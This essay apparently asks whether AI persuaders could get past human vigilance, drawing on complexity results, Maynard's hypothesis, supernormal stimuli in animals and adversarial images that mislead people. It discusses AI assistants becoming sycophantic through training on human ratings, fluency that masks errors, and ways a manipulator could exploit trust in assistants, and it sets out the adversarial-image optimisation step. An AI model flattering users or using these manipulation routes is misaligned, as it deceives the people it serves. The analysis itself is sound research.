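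A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the teacher is looking at ten funds that seem alike to her, and knows that three are sound, so she gives each a 30% chance of being sound. The adviser tells her that his fund pays out every month. Five of the ten do, and two of those are sound, so her estimate rises to 40%. He also tells her that the fund's manager used to work at a large bank. That is true of five funds too, two of them sound, so on its own it would also have raised her estimate to 40%. But only three funds have both features, and two of those are sound, so the two facts together raise her estimate to 67%. The third is the adviser's fund, which is worthless. Everything he told her is true, but he left out that the fund's auditor resigned, which is true of no sound fund and would have lowered her estimate to zero.

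As Wojtowicz puts it, "each new fact casts every other fact in a new light", so a persuader can't choose what to mention by rating each fact separately. In the worst case he has to consider combinations of facts, and each additional fact doubles their number, which reaches about a trillion with forty facts.

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. His proof starts from a well-known NP-complete puzzle, in which you are given a collection of overlapping groups and must decide whether you can choose some of them so that every member appears exactly once. He shows how to rewrite any such puzzle as a persuasion problem, so a quick general method for persuasion would also solve the puzzle quickly.

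Assembling a persuasive case takes far more work than following one, which helps explain why people accept other people's arguments even when all the facts are public. When an adviser assembles a case for a fund, a teacher can easily confirm that each fact is true and that together the facts support the fund. But she would have to do her own search to discover what a different selection of facts would have supported.

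The theorem also limits a superhuman persuader. If the only method were to try every combination, a machine a thousand times faster than its rival could handle just ten more facts, because each added fact doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. But that limit applies to the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that other cases are easy. An adviser with ten years of monthly returns can show his client only the good months. He also needs only a good enough letter, not the best possible one.

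Wojtowicz's model leaves out suspicion of the speaker's choice of facts. Its listener updates on the facts she hears and never wonders why she is hearing those ones. A vigilant listener does wonder, especially if the speaker earns a commission, and she can easily ask what he hasn't told her. So the result is about how hard it is to build a case for someone who takes it at face value. An adversary facing the teacher would also have to keep her from becoming suspicious of how he chose his facts.

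### Whether a mind can be searched like a program

Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compares AI persuasion to breaking into software. The AI company Anthropic did not explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview to break into software, but the model became good at it through general improvements in coding and reasoning. Ginis regards the human brain as another complex system full of vulnerabilities, and expects AI to become more persuasive in the same way as its language and reasoning improve.

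His point about skills that nobody trained for is fair. If persuasion improves along with everything else, a developer could build a strong persuader without meaning to. The comparison works less well for the search for flaws. An attacker can try a million times on a private copy of a program, restarting it after each failure, and any flaw he finds will exist on every machine running that version. The adviser has no copy of the teacher to practice on. She remembers the failed attempts, which may make her warier, and what works on her may not work on her sister.

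An adversary could get around this by practising on other people, as the adviser does with his million savers, or by testing letters on a model of the teacher. Practising on others finds messages that work on many people, and these may well work on her too. Using a model is riskier for him, because a search against an imperfect model tends to find whatever fools the model, which may be a quirk the real woman doesn't share. *The Power of Intelligence* looks for limits on what a superintelligence could do, and concludes that predicting the behaviour of the human brain is one area that has them. If so, no amount of intelligence would give the adviser a perfect copy to practise on. But he doesn't need to predict her every thought. A gambler who knows that a roulette wheel is slightly biased can profit without foreseeing any single spin, and an adversary who writes to a million people can succeed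 even if he is wrong about most of them.

The argument therefore seems most plausible where feedback is quick and the persuader loses nothing by failing. For example, an algorithm playing a simple choice game against people gets a response every few seconds. The argument is least plausible for a large decision that the teacher will make only once, after talking it over with her family.

### The adult and the child

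People who find the search argument too abstract often picture an adult persuading a child. A four-year-old with good vigilance for her age may still believe her father when he says the ice-cream van plays music only when it has run out of ice cream, because she doesn't know enough to see through the lie. They argue that an adult facing a superintelligence would be in the same position.

The father persuades the child partly because he is cleverer, but mostly because he knows more, including what the music is for. The child also depends on him, has few other people to ask, and has found that he is usually right, so it is sensible for her to believe him. His knowledge and her reasons for believing him are not differences in intelligence. A better test of the analogy would use cases in which the persuader is much more intelligent than the listener but no better informed and no more trusted,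 which parents and children don't provide.

The father also loses quite often. He is stronger, more experienced and far more fluent than his daughter, but he can spend half an hour failing to persuade her to eat spinach. She doesn't have to refute his arguments, because she doesn't want the spinach and can keep her mouth shut. Being vastly better at reasoning doesn't automatically make someone more persuasive when the listener knows what she wants.

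Part of the analogy still applies to the teacher. Even with a human expert, she is already close to the child's position on a subject like the fees of an offshore fund. A superintelligence might increase the number of subjects on which this is true. If an adversary knew far more than she did about almost everything, she would often know too little to check whether its claims were plausible, and would have to judge the adversary instead.

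### Traits that mislead without lying

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, thinks that judging the source may also fail, for reasons that involve neither search nor lies. He is writing about the conversational AI systems people use every day, which are fluent and helpful and, he holds, have no interests of their own in the human sense. He calls such traits honest non-signals because the systems actually have them, but the traits don't carry the information they carry in a person.

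Someone who explains tax law clearly and without hesitation has probably studied it, because such an explanation is hard to produce otherwise. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its sentences are equally smooth whether they are right or wrong, so their smoothness is not evidence of study.

Maynard argues that people discount a signal only if it looks easy to produce. Anyone can claim to sell the best coffee in town, and because everybody knows that the claim takes no effort, nobody gives it much weight. A page of clear technical prose looks like the product of years of learning and an hour of work, as it would be if a person had written it, and readers can't tell from the page that it took almost no effort.

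Two more features of AI assistants keep users from becoming suspicious as they usually would. Claims that take little effort to make normally come from someone with an obvious motive, such as a salesman on commission, but an AI assistant seems to gain nothing from being believed. An advertisement also gives everyone the same message, whereas the assistant answers the user's own question, which would take attention, and therefore some goodwill, from a person.

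This part of the hypothesis is convincing but limited. Human swindlers have always spoken fluently about things they don't understand, and people in lie-detection experiments already trust a credible manner too much. But a human swindler can bluff on only a few subjects and dreads meeting a real expert, while a language model can keep up the same manner on any subject for as long as the teacher keeps asking questions.

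Maynard describes four mechanisms by which these traits might get around vigilance. One is fluency without understanding. People tend to judge a sentence more likely to be true when it is easy to process. He cites a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues in which this happened even when participants knew better, and a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which it persisted despite explicit warnings. If he is right about these studies, background knowledge protects people less than Mercier supposes. But a slightly higher truth rating in a laboratory does not show that fluency could persuade someone to transfer money.

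An AI assistant can also seem warm and competent with nothing at stake. A person who seems kind and knowledgeable is usually a good person to ask. Her kindness takes time, and she can be hurt or taken advantage of. If she is a good doctor, she will also say when a question is outside her field. An AI assistant can be patient at any hour without giving anything up, and it may sound just as confident on subjects where its training data were thin. Maynard suspects that users know they are talking to a machine but still respond to these cues out of habits formed with people. He distinguishes this from automation bias, the long-documented tendency of pilots and doctors to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, because the chatbot user misjudges what sort of thing she is trusting.

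The teacher might also let an assistant judge for her. If she asks what the fund charges, she still evaluates the answer herself. If she asks whether the fund is trustworthy, or whether her sister's objection is any good, the assistant does the evaluating. No clever message has to defeat her vigilance then, because she isn't using it. The evidence that people lose the habit of judging for themselves is thin. Maynard mentions a 2025 study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but he points out that people who dislike critical thinking may use AI more. Still, this would be the most valuable of the four mechanisms for an adversary, because he would be evaluating his own claims.

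The last mechanism is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that both the human raters and these preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Listeners are normally good at noticing flattery that serves a purpose. According to Maynard, the assistant has no such purpose and has simply become disposed to agree, so the usual signs of a flatterer may be missing. Careful reasoning may not be enough to undo the effect of a source that keeps agreeing.

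Sycophancy differs from the other three because it is a product of search. Training tries a huge number of answers and keeps the ones people approve of, some of which are wrong. This exposed a weakness in the raters' judgement that nobody had set out to find. It is better evidence for the search argument than the comparison with software, since the listeners were real people. It is also a mild case, because the raters were choosing between answers on somebody else's behalf and lost nothing when they chose badly.

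### How far the bypass hypothesis reaches

Maynard claims less than his title might suggest. He describes the framework as "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming" and says that nobody has tested it directly. He also sets aside malicious use to focus on assistants that are meant to help. He argues that even a perfectly accurate assistant could do harm if people stopped checking what it told them and then stopped checking less accurate sources too.

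The teacher's adviser is malicious, so the hypothesis needs some adjusting before it applies to him. His apparent lack of self-interest would be an ordinary lie, and if she found out who pays him, she would regain one of the main reasons to doubt him. But he could present himself as the kind of assistant she already uses. If she has learned from honest assistants that a fluent, patient, disinterested machine is usually right, he can exploit that lesson without earning any trust. Her policy of trusting such machines would be disastrous with him, even though it is a good one on average.

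Maynard expects his mechanisms to be weaker in several situations. People should be more vigilant when they are warned that a system may be unreliable or trying to mislead them, when they compare its answers with other sources, and when they see its mistakes clearly and often. Experts should catch errors in their own narrow field. People who know that they are making a consequential decision, and stop to think about it, may partly override their automatic reactions.

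That last condition matters for the savings, because he expects weaker effects on decisions like choosing a fund. The adviser would do better to start long before that decision, with months of pleasant letters about gardening and the news, so that she has stopped checking what the adviser says by the time money comes up. The condition about warnings is hard to reconcile with the study in which fluency kept its effect despite them. Perhaps a warning makes people doubt the source but doesn't stop a smooth sentence from sounding true.

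Maynard also speculates that clever people could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, are confident that they would notice a problem, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. He cites work by Kahan and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers were more politically polarised, because they used the skill to defend their own side. But he concedes that using AI more might also teach them to judge it better, and no one has tested which effect is larger.

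Whether AI systems can bypass vigilance depends largely on what people do when nothing seems wrong. Maynard, like Levine, thinks they accept what they hear. If Mercier is right that they start from distrust, AI systems can bypass vigilance only if people mistake fluency and patience for reasons to trust. Maynard thinks they do, but in the life-expectancy experiments people gave a stranger's advice little weight even though nothing about it was suspicious.

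Learning could also close the gap. Maynard allows that people might adjust to AI fairly quickly, as they did to advertising. But it is hard to find something to learn from, because a false answer can look exactly like a true one. People could learn to disregard a machine's fluency so that it no longer misled them, but they would still need another way to tell good answers from bad.

### What each route predicts

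If the search argument is right, persuasion should keep improving past Mercier's ceiling as the persuader gets more attempts and better feedback, even if its prose becomes no more eloquent. A researcher could test this by comparing two copies of one AI system, one that learns from each reply and one that starts afresh every time. The result would favour Mercier if the learning copy soon stopped improving, but would be harder for him to explain if it kept improving, especially if it shifted people's views on subjects they knew well or talked them into choices that required them to give something up.

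The bypass hypothesis predicts that vigilance will fail even against persuaders of ordinary skill. People should give identically worded advice more weight when it comes from an AI assistant with no apparent motive than when it comes from a human stranger. An experimenter could check this by repeating the life-expectancy study with an AI adviser. On Mercier's account, an unfamiliar machine with no reputation to lose should sway people no more than the stranger did. Maynard proposes other tests, predicting that people will believe an AI system's answers less readily when hesitations and hedges are added, and that they will be worse at spotting flattery from an AI system than the same flattery from a person.

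Warnings should help to distinguish the two routes. If the teacher's problem is that she misreads fluency and patience, telling her that the adviser produces both without effort should restore much of her protection. The same warning would help less against search, because the adviser could search again for letters that work on people who have been warned. He needs replies to do that, and he will get none from her if she stops opening his letters.

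## What supernormal stimuli show about evolved responses

A newly hatched herring gull gets food by pecking at its parent's bill, which makes the parent bring up a meal. The bill is yellow with a red spot near the tip, and chicks peck at it without having learned to. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen began showing chicks cardboard gull heads with altered bills and counting the pecks. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes the results Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported in 1950. A head with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one, and a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip drew the most, though it hardly looked like a gull.

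The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue does. If human trust works the same way, some manner or wording might make the teacher trust her adviser more than she has ever trusted an honest person. Her experience wouldn't help her identify it, because nobody she has met would have used it.

### What later experiments found

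Tinbergen's most famous gull experiment was about the colour of the spot, and his account of it became tidier over time. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, writes that Tinbergen left his original data sheets and models at Leiden University, and that ten Cate found they didn't match the published story. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen attributed this to showing the red model much more often than the others, so that the chicks lost interest in it.

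He had some evidence for this. According to a 2009 *Nature* news story, reposted by Talpa in *The red spot*, he compared red and black fairly, found that red won, and used the result to correct his earlier figures. He was open about the correction at first, but by his 1951 and 1953 books he had stopped mentioning it, so readers would have taken the corrected figures for raw data.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, found that red again failed to come first when they showed it more often than the other colours, but did come first when they showed all the colours equally often. Tinbergen had correctly guessed the second result without running that version of the experiment. The findings also show that a strong cue can lose its effect through repetition, which would be a concern for an adviser who writes every day.

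These corrections apply to the spot, not the rod, but Tinbergen and Perdeck never tested the rod's advantage statistically. Ross-Smith did, with chicks of the closely related lesser black-backed gull. In one experiment, 31 chicks from an incubator pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 times at a card model of a gull's head. In another, the rod's score was about twice the head's, 20.9 to 10.4. In a third, the difference was not significant, perhaps because most of the other models shared several of the rod's features and had already excited the chicks. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, found no advantage for a long, thin bill in another species. The effect seems real but varies a good deal, and even at its strongest it only increased a behavior the chicks already showed.

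Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the model head one at a time. Three white stripes raised the score from 10.4 to 17.1, although no gull has such stripes on its bill. Making the bill longer or thinner barely changed the score. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the rod resembled a parent's bill seen from below, but a card model of that view drew no more pecks than the ordinary head. Ross-Smith thinks the stripes may look like the segments of a worm, though she can't rule out that the response is an accident of the chick's nervous system. In an earlier study, chicks called to model heads as they would to a parent, but pecked at the rod in near silence, as if it were food.

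If she is right, the rod appeals to a different appetite, and a persuader could do something similar. The teacher might be watching for someone who seems too honest to be true, yet be persuaded by letters that make her feel less lonely.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Pecking at a stick does a chick little harm, but a case from Western Australia ended worse for the animals. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Dongara in September 1981. The males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggest in *Beetles on the Bottle* that the colour of the glass attracted the males, along with small bumps that reflected light much as the beetles' pitted surface does.

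The two men then set out four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their finding that two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and that six males landed and none left until the researchers removed it. One male they had seen earlier clung to his bottle while ants bit him. Rentz told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

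The six landings show that a bottle is enough to set off the response, but not that a male would choose a bottle over a female. Yet the bottle had the right colour and bumps only by accident. An adversary that searched for such cues on purpose would be more likely to find them, at least for an animal as simple as a beetle.

Gwynne's explanation is that sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses little by an occasional mating mistake. He had never heard of a female making one, and females have more to lose. A defence may therefore be weakest where mistakes used to do little harm. For most of human history, someone too ready to reply to a friendly stranger lost only a few minutes. The habit becomes harmful when the stranger is the teacher's adviser, who begins with friendly letters.

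### Why the response overshoots

Suppose female beetles are all between 3.5 and 4.5 centimetres long, and the longer ones lay more eggs. Males that prefer longer females will leave more offspring. A male that also refused anything longer than ten centimetres would have no further advantage, because he would never meet a female that size. Selection therefore favours a preference for longer females but has no effect on how a male responds to something twenty centimetres long. He may ignore it or find it irresistible, depending on how his nervous system happens to be built.

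Biologists have found hidden preferences of this kind by adding features that a species doesn't have. In experiments Ross-Smith mentions, female least auklets, a kind of seabird, preferred males with crests, though males of their species have none. Gulls may also have had reasons not to evolve the rod's stripes. Ross-Smith suggests that a bill that excited chicks too much would waste their energy and distract them from the food. Parents want their chicks to eat, so they have a reason to avoid this that an adversary lacks.

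*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found that how far a response can rise depends on what changes in the stimulus. When a stimulus becomes more intense, such as a louder sound, the response often keeps rising well beyond the familiar range. When the amount of stimulation stays the same and only its arrangement changes, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and isn't much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. The teacher's adviser can write more often and more warmly. If her trust follows the intensity pattern, this will keep increasing it for longer than it should. But whether a claim fits what she already knows is more like a question of arrangement, so he can't gain much there by going to extremes.

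Learned responses can also overshoot. In 1957 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres, a shade of green, but not at one of 560. When he tested other colours, the birds pecked most at 540, which he had never rewarded (Livesey and McLaren, 2009, *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*). Psychologists call this peak shift, because the strongest response moves past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one.

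An explanation by the psychologist Kenneth Spence shows how this can happen without any preference for extremes. Each lesson spreads to similar colours. The reward creates a pull that is strongest at 550 and weaker on either side, and the lack of reward creates a push that is strongest at 560. The bird's response is the pull minus the push. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Colour (nm) | 520 | 530 | 540 | 550 | 560 | 570 |
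|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull from the reward | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Push from the lack of reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Response | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

The pull is strongest at 550, but the push there reduces the response to 5. At 540 the pull is a little weaker and the push is almost gone, so the response is 6. The response falls at 530 because the colour is too unlike the rewarded one. Hanson's pigeons also responded less at 530, and their drop was sharper. Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, so a learned habit of trust could have the same weakness as an inherited one.

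Peak shift can also strengthen a defence. Young chickens that have learned to avoid one kind of larva avoid larger or redder ones even more. Similarly, someone who has lost money to a pushy salesman may be even warier of a pushier one. The greater danger is an adversary who exaggerates the traits that distinguished a person's good advisers from the bad ones.

People's responses, unlike pigeons', can keep rising as a stimulus becomes more extreme, which isn't entirely comforting. Livesey and McLaren taught people to tell apart two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, and then tested them on a wider range. At first their accuracy peaked a few steps beyond the training colours, much as a pigeon's response does. As they saw more colours, their accuracy came to rise all the way to the ends of the range. The early peak appeared in people who couldn't put the difference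 between the two greens into words. Someone who has worked out a rule such as "bluer means the right-hand key" can apply it even to the bluest colour.

In *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues (2024) asked participants to predict from a colour whether a machine would give an imaginary shock. Of the 138 who weren't guessing, 69 followed a rule and 69 went by similarity to the colour that had predicted the shock. The average of the two groups can look like peak shift even when few individuals show it.

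Suppose the teacher has noticed that her good advisers gave more thorough answers than her bad ones. An adviser who sends twelve pages within a minute of every question will seem strange to her if she judges by similarity to past advisers, but if she has inferred the rule that more thorough is better, no answer will be too thorough for her. Reasoning may remove the limit that similarity would have put on her trust.

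### Cuckoos and rare enemies

Unlike gull parents and beer bottles, common cuckoos rely on deception to get their young raised. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick that hatches pushes out the host's own eggs or young. Some hosts have evolved a defence. Reed warblers, for example, often reject an egg that doesn't look like theirs, and the cuckoos that use their nests lay eggs that match well. Dunnocks, however, accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own plain blue ones.

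One possible reason is that cuckoos began using dunnocks too recently for a defence to have evolved. Another is that a defence would lose more eggs than it saved. Suppose a bird lays four eggs and loses them all if she accepts a cuckoo's. Rejecting odd eggs would save her brood, but in one nest out of ten she would also throw out one of her own by mistake, an average loss of 0.1 eggs per nest. If cuckoos visit one nest in ten, the habit saves 0.4 eggs per nest and will spread. If they visit one in a hundred, it saves only 0.04 and will die out, even though accepting a cuckoo's egg still means losing the whole brood. With these figures, the habit saves more eggs than it loses only if cuckoos visit more than one nest in forty.

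Biologists use the term "rare-enemy effect" for a species' weakness against enemies it seldom meets. Cuckoos are also under stronger selection pressure than their hosts, because every ancestor of a living cuckoo fooled a host, while most of a host's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo.

A wholly new deceiver is the extreme case. Past generations never met it, so a defence against it would have had no benefit to outweigh even the smallest drawback. Any defence that works against it must have evolved for some other purpose, which could easily happen. A warbler that rejects one cuckoo's eggs will probably reject other odd eggs too, and people have had plenty of practice with human liars. Such defences may fail if the new deceiver doesn't give itself away in the same ways as the old ones.

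Cuckoo chicks also complicate Mercier's claim that receivers stop listening to signals that harm them. Reed warblers that would have thrown out a strange egg go on feeding a chick several times their own size. Ross-Smith attributes this kind of behaviour to the chick's large, colourful mouth and intense begging, which stimulate the parents more than their own young do, though not all research supports this explanation. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that ordinary nestlings have no honest way to show which needs the food most, so they all call as loudly as they can, even though the noise may attract predators.

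Parent birds can't protect themselves from cuckoos by ignoring hungry mouths, because nearly all the mouths they meet belong to their own chicks. Feeding those mouths helps them reproduce on average, even though it sometimes means raising a cuckoo. People are in a similar position with conversation, which is far too useful to give up because a few speakers exploit it.

### Whether engineered food is a reassuring example

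The usual human example is food. People evolved a taste for sugar, fat and salt when these were hard to find, and manufacturers now sell products that contain more of them than anything our ancestors ate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin raised this objection with Mercier, citing cheese-flavoured crisps that thousands of food scientists had helped to invent.

Mercier, who thinks people cope with modern information much as they do with modern food, replied that the damage was smaller than one might expect. Almost unlimited calories are available for little money, yet he said even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only "10% or something". That figure was an offhand estimate, but his point is fair. If taste alone decided how much people ate, cheap food should have done far more harm than it has. Fullness, habit, vanity and the cost of new clothes also limit how much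 people eat.

A 10% error can become large if it accumulates. Someone who needs 2,000 calories a day and eats 10% more takes in an extra 200 calories a day, or 73,000 a year, which is more than a month's food. The excess adds up because the error is always in the same direction, whereas errors in both directions would mostly cancel out. Weight eventually levels off, though, because a heavier body burns more.

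The teacher's savings have no such limit. If her adviser persuades her to move a tenth of what remains into his fund every year, and the fund loses all of it, she will have about 35% of her money left after ten years, though no single year's mistake will have looked enormous. Some mistakes also can't be corrected later. Someone who overeats on Sunday can eat less on Monday, but if the teacher transfers all her savings in one afternoon, judging the other 99 letters correctly won't get the money back.

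The food industry is also a fairly mild adversary. It wants people to buy more crisps, and most of its products have to suit millions of customers at once, so it doesn't adjust the flavour for one person after each bite. The 10% figure at best measures what such an industry has done so far. A persuader that worked on one person at a time, and gained more the more that person lost, might do much more harm.

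### How far trust resembles pecking

The gull chick is a poor model of a person deciding whether to believe something. Ross-Smith's chicks seemed to add features together. The whole rod drew 10.5 more pecks than the head, close to the total of about 11 she got by adding up the extra pecks that each of the rod's four features drew on its own. An animal that adds in this way is easy to exploit because enough of one feature can make up for the absence of another, as the rod's stripes more than made up for its lack of eyes and a head.

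A strong cue can't make up for failing some of a listener's checks. If the teacher insists on seeing an auditor's report, no amount of warmth from her adviser can replace it. He has to satisfy that check or keep her from making it. A supernormal stimulus for one cue is then not enough, and he may need several that work together. But people do let one quality stand in for another, as when a credible face makes a lie more believable, so a teacher who likes her adviser may decide that the report can wait.

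Learning is a larger difference, though even gull chicks learn. The youngest of Ross-Smith's wild chicks were attracted to flat card heads, but as they grew they pecked less at the cards and more at realistic models, probably because they had come to know their parents. Incubator chicks, which had no parents to learn from, responded more strongly to the rod over the first two days. Experience seems to help when it includes the real thing. The teacher has decades of experience with honest and dishonest people, and unlike the beetles, which can't warn each other about bottles, she can also hear about new kinds of fraud from others.

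Unlike a beetle that has mounted a bottle, she can also reason, for example by asking why a stranger takes such an interest in her savings. This protects her only when she stops to ask. Forming a quick impression of a face is much more like a gull chick pecking at a red rod than reading a prospectus is. If supernormal stimuli for trust exist, they are more likely to work on these impressions than on her reasoning, and the impressions may determine whether she reads the prospectus at all.

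## What images optimised to mislead viewers show about human perception

Tinbergen and Perdeck could test gull chicks only with the cardboard bills they thought of making. A computer can search through far more pictures, including ones that nobody would think of drawing. Since 2018, researchers have used such searches to look for pictures that mislead people. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether human minds have weaknesses that only a machine search would find, though recognising a cat in a picture is very different from deciding whom to trust with one's savings.

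### Making an adversarial image

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and assigns a probability to each of its labels, such as "cat" or "dog". It receives the picture as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A slight change to any of them slightly changes the probabilities. Because the classifier is a known formula, a computer can calculate all these effects at once. The gradient is the list of the direction and strength of each number's effect.

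Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a photograph of a cat as "dog". He starts by defining a quantity that falls as the probability of "dog" rises:

J(X) = −log P(dog | X)

where X is the picture. He then moves every number in the picture by a small step α, in whichever direction lowers J, and repeats this many times:

new X = old X − α × sign(gradient of J at old X)

After each step, the attacker pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than a fixed amount, ε, from its original value. If ε is 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, a value that started at 100 can end up anywhere from 68 to 132. Much smaller limits are often enough to fool a classifier. In one well-known example, a classifier labelled a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for an ordinary image file to store.

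Such tiny changes work because the attacker chooses them to push the picture towards the wrong category. If a flat boundary separated cat pictures from dog pictures, a random change to all 150,528 numbers would typically move a picture towards it by only about 1/388 of the change's total length. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) mentions a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes mistakes on noisy pictures must also be vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes. People do make such mistakes. But even if the argument is right, somebody would still have to find the pictures that fool people, which need not be the ones that fool machines.

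Nobody can calculate gradients for human vision, but an attacker can optimise an image to fool a classifier and hope that it also fools people. This is reasonable to try because images that fool one classifier often fool others with a different design or training, which researchers call transfer.

### The first experiment on people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reported the first evidence that images altered to fool classifiers can also mislead people. They altered photographs to fool ten classifiers at once and kept only those that fooled all ten, because a picture that exploits a quirk of one classifier is unlikely to work on a person. They also gave the classifiers a first layer that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the search wouldn't rely on details that a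 person looking at the centre couldn't see.

The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The masks interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The participant then pressed one of two buttons to say what the picture showed. The choice was between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. At this speed people make mistakes even with ordinary photographs, so a small extra influence can show up in their answers.

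Elsayed and colleagues tested whether an altered photograph might be harder to recognise just because it is noisier. They turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the same photograph, so that it had the same strength but no longer lined up with the picture. On two classifiers that had not been used to find the patterns, the original patterns succeeded 57% to 89% of the time and the flipped ones at most 1.5%.

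People also made more mistakes with the original patterns. Of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the flipped versions. Veerabadran and colleagues appear to describe the same experiment, since the number of participants matches in every group. They estimate that the original patterns raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones.

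In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted answer more often than chance, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. Noise alone could have made them guess, but it wouldn't have biased their guesses towards the algorithm's chosen label. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly.

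The altered photographs generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Extra time may let the brain use feedback connections that make it more robust, which would help the teacher, who can read a letter twice. Or people with unlimited time may still be vulnerable to other pictures, which these classifiers can't help find because they lack feedback connections. In that case, human vision would look safer than it is only because the classifiers were a poor model of it.

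### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a classifier confidently labels as objects. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess its answer. With two labels to choose from, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When participants chose from all 48 labels, nearly nine in ten still agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

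Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this way of counting made the agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches to beat chance. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the machine. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on most of the pictures.

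Dujmović and colleagues also changed the wrong answers offered alongside the classifier's label. One picture, which the classifier labels "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. That label is easy to guess if the others have nothing to do with orange curves, but much harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten pictures, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers generated their own pictures, which looked like television static, agreement was no better than chance.

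Most of these participants were probably matching a colour or a shape to whichever label fitted it best. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. Likewise, a letter can remind the teacher of an honest adviser's letters without convincing her that the writer is honest. Zhou and Firestone's experiments show that people can see some of what a classifier responds to, but they don't show that the images deceive people.

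### What happens without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they wanted and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, each participant saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The algorithm had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some rounds and more like a truck in others. A general preference for the sharper copy would have produced the same choice both times, so it couldn't explain answers that changed with the question.

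With the smallest changes, 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, the 389 participants chose the algorithm's favoured copy on 52% of trials. A classifier not used in the search chose it on 85.3%. Across three such experiments, with changes of up to 16 levels, the average bias was between three and seven percentage points. People therefore remain somewhat sensitive to these patterns when they look for a long time, even if the changes are tiny.

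However, participants made few errors when they had to say what a single altered picture showed, even with the largest of these changes. The bias appeared only when nothing else in the pictures favoured either answer. A bias of that size would split a million otherwise evenly divided people 520,000 to 480,000. That might help a website promote one of two similar buttons, but it would hardly affect someone with a reason to prefer one option. The teacher has strong reasons to keep her savings, but she may have no reason to open one friendly email before another, and a slight preference there could be enough to start a correspondence.

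Veerabadran and colleagues also ran a test with no time limit, using the larger changes from the first experiment. People misjudged 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the flipped controls. This suggests that a long look doesn't entirely remove the effect. But some of the extra mistakes may have happened because the changes hid parts of the animal that people needed to see.

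### Searching on a better stand-in

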